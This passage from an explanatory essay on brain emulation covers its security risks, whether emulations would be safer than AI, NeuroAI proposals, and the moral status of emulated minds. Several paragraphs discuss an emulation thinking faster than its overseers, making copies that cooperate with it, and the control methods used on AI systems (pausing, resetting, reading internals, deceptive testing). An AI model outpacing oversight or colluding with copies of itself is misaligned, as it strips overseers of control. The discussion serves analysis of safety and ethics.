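These measures could influence only researchers inside the project and people who wanted its data. A company could read the published papers and apply the methods without asking anyone. The project also gave outside researchers access to its neuromorphic machines, because wide use was one of its goals. American funders did not share the EU's civil-only restriction. DARPA paid for IBM's TrueNorth chip, and the intelligence agencies' research arm paid for MICrONS. A civil-only rule in one region cannot prevent military use of brain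 research if other governments fund the same work for defence.

### Whether emulations would be safer

Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist, and Anders Sandberg examined emulation as a security problem in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013). They concluded that the danger depends largely on whether emulation arrives before or after computing becomes cheap. If it arrives before, while computers are still slow, few people can run an emulation and society has time to adapt. If it arrives after, the first successful emulation could be copied in huge numbers almost at once.

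The previous section estimated that each emulated person would cost $40,000 an hour. At that cost, nobody could quickly create a workforce of millions, but every improvement in chips or software would weaken this barrier.

Eckersley and Sandberg also thought much would depend on computer security. A thief who copied an emulation would have a skilled worker who could be copied again and forced to cooperate. At first the size of the file would make this difficult. The synapse data alone would be about 3.5 petabytes and take a month to send at 10 gigabits a second, and the thief would then need a data centre to run the emulation. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favoured open research if computers could be kept secure, so that no single group would gain a large lead, but thought openness might make matters worse if they could not.

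The main argument for emulations is that people understand human motives better than those of an artificial network. But ordinary people have started wars and seized power, and an emulation could think faster than its overseers or make copies that cooperate with it. Its operators might also edit its brain to make it more obedient or productive, which would make human psychology a less reliable guide to its behavior. An emulation of a trustworthy person could be safer than an unfamiliar AI of equal ability if its owners did not edit its brain and someone also supervised the owners.

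*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, proposes a less demanding use of brain research, in which engineers would copy particular features of the brain that make people comparatively safe, without emulating a person's brain. The proposals include training AI to represent images more like the brain does, inferring the brain's reward functions from data, and adapting neuroscientists' methods to examine artificial neural networks.

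Some of these ideas can be tested now. The Baylor experiment, for example, used recordings from mice to make a network somewhat harder to fool with altered pictures. That is useful, but it falls far short of giving an AI trustworthy motives. Several of the paper's authors also work on connectomics, digital twins or emulation and would benefit from the funding they recommend. Their strongest proposals are those that would measurably improve an AI system within a few years, because these do not depend on brain-like AI arriving first.

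### The moral status of an emulated mind

If a faithful copy of a human brain can suffer, then switching it off, copying it without consent or running it through a simulated illness could seriously harm it, even if it poses no danger to people. Philosophers disagree about whether an emulation could suffer. Functionalists hold that a mind depends on what its parts do, so the right processes in a computer would be conscious. Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, ties consciousness to how the physical parts of a system affect one another. On this theory, an emulation on an ordinary computer would have hardly any consciousness, even if it behaved just like a human, while the same network on a suitably built neuromorphic chip might have much more.

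No behavioural test can settle whether a brain emulation is conscious, since both those who think it could be and those who doubt it expect a perfect emulation to say that it is. In *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), Sandberg therefore recommends that researchers assume, as a precaution, that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. An emulated mouse would get at least the protection of a laboratory mouse, including pain relief.

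Existing law doesn't protect simulated animals. The EU's directive on animal experiments covers living vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses, so it protects a laboratory mouse but not a simulated one. It doesn't cover flies, whether living or simulated.

Sandberg's rule is easy to apply to today's systems because neither CerebroSim nor Eon's fly is close enough to an original for the presumption to matter much. It would become important for a mouse emulation that learned and responded to injury as a mouse does. Researchers would have to run many faulty versions before they got one right, and some of the faults might cause pain.

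An emulation's moral status also conflicts with safety. Pausing an AI system, resetting it, reading its internal activity and deceiving it in tests are among the most useful ways to control it, but doing the same to an emulated person would resemble imprisonment or experimentation without consent. The more seriously a government takes an emulation's rights, the fewer of these methods its operators can use. Consent from the person whose brain is scanned would help, but that person cannot easily consent for copies that will go on to have their own experiences and wishes. Before the first emulation runs, lawmakers would need to decide who may create one, who can speak for it and whether anyone may delete it.
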